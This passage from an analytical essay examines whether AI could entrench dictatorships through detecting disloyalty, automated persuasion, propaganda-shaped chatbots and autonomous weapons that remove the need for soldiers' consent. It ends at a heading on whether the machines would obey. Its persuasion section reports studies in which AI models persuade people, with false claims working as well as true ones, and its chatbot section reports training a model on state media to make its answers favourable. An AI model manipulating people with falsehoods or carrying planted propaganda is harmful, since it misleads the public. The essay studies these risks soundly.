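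Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is the "health code" system that China used during the Covid-19 pandemic. A phone app showed green, yellow or red, and a red code could confine someone to home. They write that the system wrongly confined some people, and that in 2022 officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. Public anger at the restrictions contributed to protests in several cities that November, and the government lifted many of the rules on 7 December. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern of tightening and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash".

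The case is weak evidence about finding disloyal people. The app was meant to control a disease, and people were protesting mainly against lockdowns, not mistaken predictions about their politics. In Henan, officials apparently chose their targets deliberately, so the problem was abuse of the system rather than a badly set threshold.

The point about officials is stronger, especially for tests of the elite. Local officials may hide alerts when their superiors want calm, or exaggerate threats when their superiors want vigilance. Companies may overstate how well their products work. A security chief who runs a loyalty test could clear his friends and accuse his rivals, so the ruler would need another way to tell whether the chief himself was loyal.

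Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can help a state identify known people, filter predictable messages and sort leads for human investigators. They also think people may obey because they overestimate the system. Richard Nixon saw a similar use for polygraphs, saying on a 1971 White House recording that he didn't know how accurate they were but knew they would frighten people. An AI system may lose this effect once people see it make obvious mistakes, and until then the effect makes preference falsification worse.

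### Does repression spoil the data?

Some researchers argue that AI trained on data from a dictatorship will inherit the dictator's ignorance. Farrell, Newman and Wallace made this argument in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), before most of the research on it existed. If police already suspect a minority, for example, they arrest more of its members. A system trained on those arrests will flag the minority as dangerous and lead to more arrests, which seem to confirm the prediction. Democracies have this problem too, but the people affected can complain, and journalists and courts can expose mistakes. In a dictatorship, the ruler may see only figures that support what he already believes.

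Farrell later described the article's arguments as "plausibility claims". In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023), he pointed to better evidence from the political scientist Eddie Yang, who had reached a similar view independently. Yang argues that repression makes people avoid sensitive subjects or write about them in coded language, so an AI system has fewer honest examples to learn from. The AI should therefore get worse at recognising dissent as the state becomes more repressive.

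Yang tested this on 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media site, using a Chinese company's model that scores how politically sensitive a post is. Accuracy fell as repression increased, especially during political crises, according to the abstract of Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. During a crisis, people begin to say things they had previously kept to themselves, and a ruler most needs the system to work. Farrell reports that adding more censored posts made almost no difference.

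Censorship can also change what a model learns about politics in general. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, compared language tools trained on Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, with tools trained on the uncensored Chinese Wikipedia. The two sets linked ideas such as democracy and collective action with very different adjectives.

Rulers can partly remedy this by using data from freer countries. In Yang's experiment, adding Twitter posts by Chinese speakers made the model significantly more accurate. The Hong Kong activist Nathan Law is more doubtful, writing in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026) that people inside China use slang and coded phrases that rarely appear abroad, and that human reviewers still decide the difficult cases. Both can be right if foreign data improves the system but doesn't make it reliable.

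Caplan thought a totalitarian world government would be more secure without free countries to compete with. But if Yang is right, such a government would also lose its best source of honest political writing, and would have to rely on older material that became less useful as language changed.

But Yang studied censorship, and his results apply only indirectly to a search for disloyal generals. A censorship model has to recognise forbidden ideas in the writing of millions of strangers, whereas a ruler who suspects 50 officers can have people read everything those officers write and compare it with what the officers do.

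### What behaviour can reveal

Plotters who lie about their opinions still have to meet, move money and contact the units they need. Dafoe may have had this in mind when he suggested that people's everyday use of digital systems could reveal their intentions. If it can, a ruler could look for an officer who suddenly sends his family abroad, or for several commanders who turn off their phones at the same time, and might not need a conventional lie detector.

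Some evidence suggests that digital records reveal political views. A 2013 study by Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel used the Facebook "likes" of about 58,000 volunteers to predict their personal traits. Given one Democrat and one Republican, the model correctly identified which was which 85% of the time. But the volunteers had little reason to hide their politics, and every pair was evenly split between the parties by design. Finding a few plotters among people who know the state is watching is much harder.

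Opponents can falsify their behaviour as well as their speech. They can leave their phones at home, as Anastasopoulos and Lian point out, or keep to their usual routines. This is harder than repeating a slogan, because plotters have to coordinate and a missing phone signal may look suspicious. Surveillance could therefore make a coup harder to organise even if it never identified a plotter with certainty.

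Elite behaviour is also hard to interpret. Generals meet, call each other and move troops as part of their jobs, so preparations for a coup may look like ordinary work until the last few hours. A system trained on past coups would have few examples, and plotters could study the same ones.

Even good information is useful only if the ruler can act on it. In 2023, Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of the Wagner mercenary group, publicly attacked Russia's military leadership for months before his men marched towards Moscow that June. Vladimir Putin could see without AI that Prigozhin was angry, but Russia had been relying on Wagner's fighters in Ukraine, which made it harder to act against him.

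## Can automated persuasion keep a regime in power?

A ruler who can't identify his opponents might try to change their minds instead. Language models are now better at changing minds than skilled human persuaders, at least in short text conversations. But most of the effect fades within months, and nobody has shown that this kind of persuasion can keep a dictatorship in power. Research on older propaganda suggests that rulers may gain as much from discouraging their opponents as from winning them over.

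Dafoe wrote that "scalable and effective persuasion" could help shift power to states, but did not say whom a state would need to persuade, or of what. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, he spoke of "tailored persuasion" and pointed to the money advertisers spend learning how to sell products to individuals. But an advertiser succeeds if a few more people buy something, whereas a ruler needs enough people not to rebel, and those who might rebel are probably the hardest to convince.

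### What propaganda is for

Propaganda and censorship can help a ruler in at least four ways:

- Belief: people come to think that the regime is good, or that its enemies are bad.
- Signalling: people see how much the regime controls and decide that resistance is hopeless, whatever they think of it.
- Distraction: people pay attention to something other than their grievances.
- Preventing coordination: people who already oppose the regime can't find each other or agree on when to act.

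*The Paradox of Soft Propaganda* (Zhang and Liu, 2025) lists further mechanisms that researchers have proposed, including "presumed influence", in which a person rejects a message but assumes that others believe it, and so expects few of them to join a protest.

More convincing arguments directly help with only the first aim. For the others, a regime mainly needs to produce a lot of content, control the media, or delete what people write.

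### Radio and textbooks

The best-known evidence that propaganda changes minds comes from Germany. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) used a sudden change in who controlled the radio. From 1929, the government broadcast political news that favoured democracy and almost never let the Nazis speak. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, Nazi officials spoke on the radio 28 times in five weeks, up from four times in the previous ten years. The economists estimated radio signal strength in 958 districts and compared how districts with better and worse reception voted.

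They calculated that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2%. In March 1933, after the Nazis had taken control of radio, they would have won 41.0% without it instead of 43.9%. Five weeks of broadcasts therefore gained the party about three points, roughly a quarter of its rise since the previous election.

Elections under the dictatorship no longer measured support, so Adena and colleagues looked at antisemitic letters to a Nazi newspaper and at early deportations of Jews, which mostly followed denunciations by ordinary Germans. Both were more common where people could hear Nazi radio. But in places with a sizeable Jewish community and little history of antisemitism, radio had the opposite effect. The broadcasts probably worked at least partly by changing people's views, because merely learning that they could attack Jews without punishment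 should not have made people less hostile anywhere.

Schools can persuade too. In *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Davide Cantoni, Yuyu Chen and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University. Chinese provinces had introduced a new politics curriculum in different years, so students of similar ages had used different textbooks. Those who had studied the new curriculum trusted officials more and were more sceptical of free markets, as the government had intended.

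Both studies show that a state can change political opinions using old technology. Neither measures how much longer the regime lasted as a result.

### Propaganda that nobody believes

Much propaganda is too crude to convince anyone, but the political scientist Haifeng Huang (2015) argued that it can still help a ruler by showing how much the state is able to impose on people. In a survey, he found that Chinese students who knew more of the propaganda in their political education courses were no more satisfied with the government, but were more likely to think it was strong and less willing to take part in dissent.

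In *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda*, Huang measured the effects of propaganda in an experiment on 598 people in China in April 2016. He showed three groups real propaganda: a poem idolising Xi Jinping, an editorial attacking an outspoken property tycoon, and a report that 95% of overseas viewers had enjoyed a state television gala. A fourth group saw none. On average, the propaganda made people think worse of the country and more interested in moving abroad, but it also reduced their willingness to protest by about seven points on a 100-point scale. The experiment measured only what people said just after reading, and its small online sample was younger and better educated than the population. Huang warned that such propaganda may cause problems for a regime if its control later weakens.

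If Huang is right that propaganda signals a government's strength, automation could weaken that signal. A message demonstrates strength only if a weak government could not have sent it. Once anyone can produce a million posts for a few dollars, the posts are little evidence of the state's power. A government could still demonstrate control by filling every television channel with the same programme, but AI contributes little to that.

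In *Propaganda and Protest in Autocracies* (2021), Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter analysed state-run newspapers from 30 countries. When pro-regime coverage rose by one standard deviation, the odds of a protest the next day were 15% lower. Half of this effect disappeared within five to ten days, and little remained after a month. Editors might print more praise when they expect a quiet week, so the newspapers may not have caused the whole difference. If they did, a regime would need to repeat its message constantly, which automation would make easier.

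### Distraction and censorship

For *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts* (2017), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts studied leaked emails from the internet propaganda office of a district in Jiangxi province. The emails contained nearly 44,000 posts that the office had arranged, mostly written by officials posing as ordinary citizens. The posts praised China and the Communist Party or changed the subject, and rarely argued with critics. They came in bursts, often when the authorities feared unrest. Extrapolating from this one district, the political scientists estimated that the government fabricated about 448 million posts a year nationwide, though that figure is uncertain. The study does not show whether the posts worked.

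A small language model could write that many 50-word posts for a few tens of thousands of dollars at 2025 prices. But the posts would compete for the same readers, so ten times as many would not distract ten times as many people. Better persuasion might tempt officials to start arguing with critics, though replying also draws attention to the criticism.

King, Pan and Roberts found in a 2013 study of deleted posts that Chinese censors cared most about preventing coordination. They often left criticism of officials online but removed posts that might lead people to gather in the streets, including some that supported the government. Xi's government has since become less tolerant of criticism as well.

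In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang studied about 1,800 university students in Beijing over 18 months and gave some of them free software for reaching blocked websites. Nearly half of those who received it never used it, and almost none of the others spent time on foreign news. Chen and Yang then gave some students small rewards for answering quizzes about articles in foreign media. These students kept reading foreign news after the rewards ended, trusted their own government less and became more pessimistic about China's economy.

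A regime may therefore need to do little persuading while people have no habit of looking for other information, but the habit can last once they acquire it. William Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, found that when China blocked Instagram in 2014, millions of its users got software to bypass the block. Many then joined other banned sites such as Twitter and Facebook.

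### How persuasive are language models?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion, which tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model that tried to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the persuasive set-ups moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. Talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

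These results give little support to Dafoe's emphasis on tailored persuasion. Giving the models information about a person's views or background increased the effect by only 0.43 points on average, whereas telling a model to present facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. A ruler who used surveillance data to choose arguments for each citizen might therefore gain little, although the study did not test personalization based on the far more detailed files that a police state could compile.

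The study also suggests that a government would not need help from a leading AI company. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict which replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose among replies from a small model that anyone can download. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, making it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human experts, which the 2025 experiments had not done. It covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Three of its four experiments measured changes of opinion on ten British policy issues. The table shows the effects in percentage points, relative to people who chatted to an AI about a non-political subject.

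| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Effect of the humans | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, the AI and canvassers from a fundraising firm asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about seven pence.

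The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could hardly tell when a partner was making things up. A government willing to lie would therefore have little reason to keep its chatbot accurate, at least on subjects people can't check from their own experience.

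The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, between five and ten months after the opinion experiments. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

Repetition might prevent some of this decline. Suppose a conversation moves opinion by 12 points and 40% of any effect survives each month. If the effects add up, monthly conversations would eventually keep opinion between 8 and 20 points above where it started. The assumption that the effects add up is untested, and it is generous because later conversations would contain fewer new arguments.

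Getting 50 million people to discuss politics with a government chatbot and read its answers would be much harder than paying for the answers. Six replies of 294 words each come to about 2,400 tokens, which would cost two to three cents at $10 per million tokens, a common price for the output of a large model in 2025. Writing the replies for one conversation with each of 50 million people would cost about $1.2 million. At 14 minutes per conversation, the same work would occupy about 73,000 human persuaders full-time for a month.

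### State influence on chatbots

A government can reach people more easily through the chatbots they already use for other purposes. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required companies that offer chatbots to the public to make sure the output reflects "core socialist values".

Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026), in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from China and elsewhere. Two of the Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Baidu, refused to answer about a third of the questions, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. Sander Noels and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, compared 14 models from China, Russia and Western countries and found some censorship everywhere, mostly on subjects that were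 sensitive in the company's home country.

State media can also influence models that no government controls. In *Propaganda Is Already Influencing Large Language Models*, Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues (2025) found large amounts of Chinese state propaganda in public collections of Chinese text that developers use for training. Commercial models could reproduce distinctive phrases from it, and they described China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. To test whether propaganda could cause such a difference, the researchers trained an open model further on state media, and its answers became more favourable.

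Researchers disagree about how easily a state can get chatbots to repeat its false claims. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites about a third of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, found false claims in only about 5% of answers. They thought that chatbots repeated them mainly when reliable sources had written little on the subject. If so, a state has the most influence over chatbots where it has already silenced other writers, as it can within its own borders.

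These studies examine what chatbots write but don't measure what their users come to believe. Chen and Yang's experiment suggests that the answers could still matter, because a student who would never look for a foreign newspaper might ask a chatbot about a protest or a banking crisis. A foreign chatbot could give that student information the state wanted to hide, whereas a censored one could make further searching seem unnecessary. Dafoe hoped that AI filters might help people avoid unreliable news and find counter-arguments, but in a dictatorship the government can decide which filters people use.

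### From experiments to dictatorships

A dictatorship differs from a British online experiment in several ways, and not all of them favour the ruler.

The participants in both British studies were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation. Most citizens would not seek one out, so the experiments probably overstate what a regime could achieve. A regime can force people to take part, but it can't easily make them pay attention. In 2019, the Chinese Communist Party introduced Xuexi Qiangguo, a study app that awards points for reading and watching political material. Many officials and party members came under pressure to earn points, and programmers soon shared software that collected them automatically.

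However, a dictatorship can silence the people who would make the opposing case, which British participants could hear the next day. This censorship could make persuasion last longer if the effects faded because people heard good counter-arguments, but it would make little difference if they simply forgot what the AI had told them.

Distrust would make a regime's chatbot less persuasive. British participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI, and had little reason to suspect a government. Huang, Wang and Shao (2018) surveyed 1,326 internet users in Beijing for *How Propaganda Moderates the Influence of Opinion Leaders on Social Media* and found that prominent commentators could influence opinions on policy when people did not see them as part of a propaganda campaign. A regime could hide its role, but it would have to keep it hidden across millions of conversations.

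Hackenburg and colleagues tested opinions on particular policies, which are probably easier to change than a person's view of a government they have lived under for decades. In *Framing Foreign Aid*, Shen and Huang found that different ways of presenting China's foreign aid had no average effect on Chinese respondents' support for it. They thought this was probably because respondents had already heard the state's case too often. New messages may therefore add little in a country already full of propaganda, even if earlier propaganda had a large effect.

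A change in average opinion is also a poor guide to the chance of an uprising. In Kuran's example of ten people, nine ended up protesting after one woman's threshold fell from 20% to 10%. If propaganda had raised the third person's threshold from 20% to 30%, only two people would have protested. Persuading the tenth person, who joins only when everyone else has, would have made no difference. A ruler can't observe these thresholds, so he can't know whom to persuade.

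Persuading the public would also do little to protect a ruler from his own allies. Ministers and generals know more about the regime's failures than most citizens do, and those who plan a coup usually want power or safety, so arguments are unlikely to dissuade them. Popular support might still deter them if they expected people to resist a coup.

Researchers could measure how automated persuasion affects support for a regime by giving some citizens of a dictatorship a chatbot trained to favour the state, giving others a neutral one, and comparing their views a year later. Few dictators would allow a fair test, and the research could put participants in danger or help the regime improve its propaganda. It would be safer to wait for a government to introduce a pro-state chatbot in some regions before others, and then compare unrest between them, much as Adena and colleagues compared districts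 with different radio reception.

Any survey would also have to deal with preference falsification, where people hide their real views. One method is the list experiment, in which people report how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Half the respondents get a list with an extra statement supporting the government, and the difference between the two groups' averages is an estimate of the share who agree with it. Using this method, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, estimated support for the Chinese Communist Party at between 50% and 70%, compared with over 90% when they asked directly.

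List experiments protect respondents but need very large samples. If answers have a standard deviation of one statement, a study comparing the two chatbots would need about 12,500 people for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in support. Having the same chance of detecting a two-point difference, about the size of the effect that remained in the British follow-up, would require more than 300,000 people.

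## Would autonomous weapons remove the need for soldiers' consent?

A ruler needs people willing to use force when surveillance and propaganda fail to prevent mass protests. Autonomous weapons would reduce the number of people who have to agree, but probably not to zero, and the few who remained could threaten the ruler more than the soldiers whom the weapons replaced. The machines that armies and police were openly using by 2025 could kill, but they could do little else that putting down an uprising requires.

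The clearest causal argument in Dafoe's agenda is that autonomous weapons would remove a check on large-scale repression. Such repression needs many people to obey, and their refusal has sometimes brought leaders down, but these weapons would work without them. The idea that rulers depend on their soldiers' consent goes back at least to 1741, when David Hume wrote that an emperor of Rome could drive his subjects like beasts but had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion".

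In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe applied the point to failed coups as well as fallen governments. When Wiblin remarked that a major state needed only the willingness to build such a system, Dafoe added that a public with power would also have to fail to defend itself.

### When armies refuse to shoot

Police and security agencies handle most everyday repression, but they have too few people to stop a crowd of tens of thousands. Therefore, Svolik (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators*, called soldiers a dictator's "repressive agent of last resort".

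The political scientist Eva Bellin argued in *The Robustness of Authoritarianism in the Middle East* (2004) that a regime survives demands for democracy if its security forces have both the capacity and the will to crush them. South Korea's government had the capacity in 1987 but lacked the will, and Benin's had only the will in 1989. Bellin traced capacity and will to four conditions: money to pay and equip the forces, foreign support, how far promotion depends on merit rather than personal ties, and how many people protest.

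In *Reconsidering the Robustness of Authoritarianism in the Middle East* (2012), Bellin tested her argument against the Arab uprisings of 2011. She found that wherever serious protest broke out, the regime's survival depended on whether the army would shoot. The armies of Tunisia and Egypt held their fire, and the rulers fell. Bahrain's army fired, with Saudi help, and the king kept power. Libya's army split, and civil war followed. She thought that all the armies, except perhaps Bahrain's, had enough men and weapons, so she attributed the different outcomes to their willingness to use them.

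Bellin also explained that officers hesitate to shoot a large, peaceful crowd because doing so damages the army's reputation, and because soldiers are more likely to disobey or desert the more the protesters resemble them. Commanders who owe their careers to the ruler's family, sect or business network have more reason to shoot, because they expect to fall with him. A machine would have no reputation or relatives to consider, which makes Dafoe's argument plausible. But several Arab regimes survived 2011 without facing a mass uprising, so soldiers' consent was never tested there.

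The best-known numbers on defections come from Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth's 2008 article *Why Civil Resistance Works*, which compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006. They counted only large-scale defections, in which security forces stopped carrying out orders. These occurred in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of the successful violent ones.

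Stephan and Chenoweth wrote that defections made a nonviolent campaign 46 times more likely to succeed. That figure refers to the odds of success against failure, so the probability rises by much less. If a campaign had a 50% chance of success without defections, its odds with them would be 46 to 1, or a 98% chance, which is about twice as high. Chenoweth and Stephan (2011) expanded the article into a book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, which gave a lower figure. According to a review in E-International Relations, the book found that defections raised the probability of success by 60%.

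Soldiers may also defect because a campaign is already winning. The 2008 article used one observation per campaign, from the year it peaked, and Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledged that they could not establish cause and effect. They also could not include movements that governments crushed at the start, when security forces presumably obeyed.

In a broader critique, *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) later re-examined the book and concluded that it misreported some results and that others changed under modest, reasonable changes to the statistical model. Chenoweth and Stephan issued an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026. The criticism is mainly about whether nonviolent campaigns do better than violent ones, not about soldiers, but it is a good reason to be cautious about the size of any estimate from these data.

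Even taken at face value, the figures imply that obedient machines would protect a ruler only partly. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, and nearly half of those successes involved no large-scale defection. If machines had prevented every defection, and every campaign that relied on one had failed, the success rate would have fallen to about 25%.

Soldiers can also refuse in several ways. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, found that nonviolent campaigns make security forces more likely to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw their support, while desertion and changing sides are more likely in violent campaigns. Automation may affect shirking most, because a soldier can aim high or arrive late without openly disobeying, but a machine would do so only if it malfunctioned or somebody tampered with it.

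### Leipzig and Beijing, 1989

On 9 October 1989, at least 70,000 people marched through Leipzig after prayers for peace in four churches. The East German regime had openly threatened to use firearms. Activists had distributed 30,000 leaflets asking both demonstrators and security forces to avoid violence. According to *October 9, 1989*, a page by the Runde Ecke museum in Leipzig's former Stasi headquarters, the police chief suggested a retreat, and the country's leader, Erich Honecker, could not be reached. The 8,000 waiting security personnel withdrew, and protests spread across the country. Honecker lost his post little more than a week later.

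Local officials in Leipzig had no precise orders from Berlin and had to decide for themselves, so this was not a simple case of soldiers disobeying an order to shoot. DW's *The peaceful protest that brought down East Germany* suggests that the size of the crowd may have overwhelmed the security forces, who had also expected the protesters to be violent. Machines programmed to wait for an order from Berlin would also have stayed still, but machines with a standing instruction to clear the streets might have caused a massacre, since no leaflet could have influenced them.

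In Beijing that May, crowds blocked the first troops the Chinese government sent to impose martial law. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Army, refused to lead his men into the city. The authorities replaced him and later imprisoned him, and his army took part in the assault of 3 and 4 June, in which troops killed at least several hundred people. Bellin's 2004 article cites Tiananmen and the Syrian army's killing of thousands in Hama in 1982 as cases where leaders used force despite the serious consequences.

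Xu's case is a problem for any simple version of Dafoe's premise, because a commander's refusal checks a leader only if the leader can't replace him or if other commanders follow his example.

### How many commanders have to obey?

Suppose a crackdown needs ten commanders, and each has a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, all ten will obey about 35% of the time (0.9^10). If machines that always work replace eight of them, the ruler needs only two people, and his chance of success rises to 81% (0.9^2).

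Real commanders watch the crowd, the ruler and one another, so their decisions are not independent. Suppose that in four crises out of five the regime looks secure, and each commander has a 99% chance of obeying. In the fifth the regime looks doomed, and each has only a 54% chance. The average chance is still 90%, but the commanders now tend to obey or refuse together. The table compares these cases with two others.

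| Assumption | Ten commanders | Two commanders and eight machines |
|---|---|---|
| All must act; decisions independent | 35% | 81% |
| All must act; decisions partly linked | 72% | 84% |
| All must act; everyone makes the same choice | 90% | 90% |
| Any eight are enough; decisions independent | 93% | 100% |

The benefit in the first row is misleadingly large. If officers usually act together, or if the ruler can manage without two of them, as China's leaders managed without Xu, then human forces are already fairly reliable and machines add less.

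How much machines would help also depends on how secure the regime looks, which the average doesn't show. In the partly linked case, the chance that everyone obeys when the regime looks doomed is about 0.2% with ten commanders and 29% with two. Automation could therefore make little difference in most years but a large difference in the few when a crisis could bring the ruler down.

### The price of soldiers' loyalty

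Soldiers who obey orders to crush an uprising can also threaten a ruler. The weapons and privileges that let an army do this also let it overthrow the government, which Svolik calls a moral hazard. A dictator can reduce that risk by keeping his army weak, but this leaves him less protected against a popular uprising.

Tunisia's presidents chose to keep the army small, poorly equipped and out of politics, and relied on the police. When protests overwhelmed the police in January 2011, General Rachid Ammar, by Svolik's account, defied orders to help them, and President Ben Ali fled. Some later accounts question whether Ben Ali ever ordered the army to shoot. Either way, he had no force that was both strong enough to save him and dependent on him.

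Other rulers have looked for soldiers who would not identify with the crowd. Saddam Hussein filled Iraq's security services with men from his home region, Muammar Gaddafi gave sensitive posts to relatives, and the Assads favoured fellow Alawites, a religious minority in Syria. Bahrain's monarchy had help from 1,200 Saudi troops. Autonomous weapons would be a new way to pursue the same goal. The older methods have not always lasted, and much of Syria's army abandoned its posts when rebels advanced in late 2024.

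In Svolik's theory, a ruler's relationship with his army depends on how much he needs it. A ruler who hardly needs the army controls it, while one who can't survive without it gives it whatever it wants. Cuban governments did this in the 1930s, when the army chief Fulgencio Batista had Congress remove a president who had vetoed one of the army's bills. Between these extremes, the two sides bargain, each testing how far the other will go, and sometimes they misjudge. Svolik (2013), in *Contracting on Violence*, therefore predicted that military intervention is most likely when the threat from the population is intermediate, and his data on many countries supported this.

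The theory implies that automation could make a coup more likely for some years before making one less likely, a possibility Dafoe did not discuss. A ruler who depends heavily on his army and starts replacing it with machines would pass through the intermediate range, where the army can still remove him but he has begun to resist its demands. Officers who saw they were about to lose their influence would also have a reason to act early.

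### What could the machines do by 2025?

The war in Ukraine provides most of the evidence on autonomous weapons in combat. By 2025, both sides were using small drones that could lock on to a target the pilot had chosen and complete the attack after losing their radio link. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with drones and ground robots and no infantry. In July 2025, another brigade said its machines had taken Russian soldiers prisoner. People controlled the robots remotely in both operations.

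Weapons that choose their own targets exist. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made drones programmed to attack without a link to an operator, though it did not establish whether the drones had killed anyone autonomously.

Police have used much less capable machines:

- In 2016, police in Dallas killed a gunman by sending a bomb-disposal robot towards him with an explosive charge.
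- In 2022, the Israeli army installed remote-controlled turrets in the West Bank that could fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets.
- In 2023, New York's police began a trial of a patrol robot in the Times Square subway station. It could not climb stairs, and officers had to accompany it. The trial ended after a few months.
- In February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana used drones to drop tear gas on protesting farmers, some of whom flew kites to try to bring the drones down.

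People operated or escorted the machines in all four cases. The cases also show that attacking a crowd is much easier than policing a city. After a crowd scatters, someone has to arrest the organisers, search homes, guard prisoners and hold the streets for weeks, often among people who look alike to a camera. A ruler willing to kill indiscriminately needs less of this, and fear of the machines might keep many people at home. But he would still face what Stephan and Chenoweth call backfire, in which violence against peaceful people turns the regime's supporters and foreign governments against it. Civil servants could defect in response, even if machines had replaced the soldiers.

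Remote control could weaken soldiers' consent as a check on rulers long before weapons become fully autonomous. An operator in a distant building doesn't face the crowd and is less likely to recognise a neighbour in it. A ruler would also need fewer people. If each operator could supervise ten machines, and each machine did the work of one person, a force the size of the one at Leipzig would need 800 people instead of 8,000. The ruler could then select them more carefully, pay them more and recruit them from a loyal minority.

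### The people a ruler would still need

An automated force would still depend on several groups of people:

- commanders, who decide when to use it and against whom
- programmers, who write and update the software and could hide instructions in it
- technicians, who charge, arm, transport and repair the machines
- suppliers of motors, chips, explosives and AI models, many of them abroad

Autonomous weapons could still need many people to keep them running. The US Air Force once estimated that keeping a single Predator drone in the air for 24 hours took 168 people. Small drones need far fewer, but they break often and run for less than an hour on a battery.

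Most of these people would be far from the violence, and a technician who changes batteries may not know what the next flight is for. A ruler could avoid their refusal more easily than a soldier's, by hiding the purpose of their work or stockpiling parts before a crisis. Their refusal would also take longer to have an effect. Drones might keep flying for months after a factory stops sending motors, whereas a soldier who refuses to shoot can save the people in front of him.

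Two of Bellin's four conditions, merit-based promotion and large crowds, weaken a human army's will to shoot, and they would matter much less if machines did the shooting. The other two, money and foreign support, provide capacity and could matter more, especially to a country that can't make its own chips. A foreign government that stopped supplying parts or software might restrain a regime in some of the ways a reluctant army does now.

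An AI company can refuse to let a government use its models for autonomous weapons, but the government can often find another supplier. In February 2026, Anthropic declined to let the US Department of Defense use its models for fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. The administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department, which OpenAI said included similar limits. A dictator could also download a publicly available model, which its developer couldn't then withdraw.

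Commanders and programmers would be the greatest danger to the ruler. *Preventive Repression* (2018), by Tiberiu Dragu and Adam Przeworski, presents a model in which the specialised agents who stop opposition from forming can use their position to gain political influence at the ruler's expense. A few people who controlled every weapon would have even more of this leverage. An army commander who rebels has to persuade other units to join him or stay out of the way, but someone who controlled the weapons' software might be able to turn all of them on the ruler at once.

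The ruler could divide control among several people, but this involves a trade-off. Suppose he gives keys to three officials. Each has a 90% chance of approving his order to fire on a crowd, and a 5% chance in any year of wanting to use the machines against him. If they decide independently, the risks of refusal and revolt both depend on how many keys an order requires.

| Keys needed | Ruler's order goes through | Officials could seize the machines that year |
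|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.9% | 14% |
| Any two | 97% | 0.7% |
| All three | 73% | 0.01% |

Requiring two keys gives the ruler most of what he wants. This supports Dafoe's worry, because a small, carefully chosen group might be enough to carry out large-scale repression. But three officials who work together are unlikely to decide independently, and those who want to rebel will try to recruit each other. The ruler would also have to trust whoever built the locks. He could keep the only key himself, but then nobody could use the weapons if he were ill, abroad or out of contact, as Honecker was on the night of the Leipzig march.

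A ruler with autonomous weapons would still depend on people, but on fewer of them. This is probably worse for the population, because a handful of officials chosen for loyalty are less likely than thousands of conscripts to object to a massacre. The ruler would face less risk of his orders being refused but, unless he divided control well, a greater risk of betrayal.

### Would the machines obey?

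The calculations so far assume that machines always do what the ruler wants, but machines might fail to act when ordered or act without orders.

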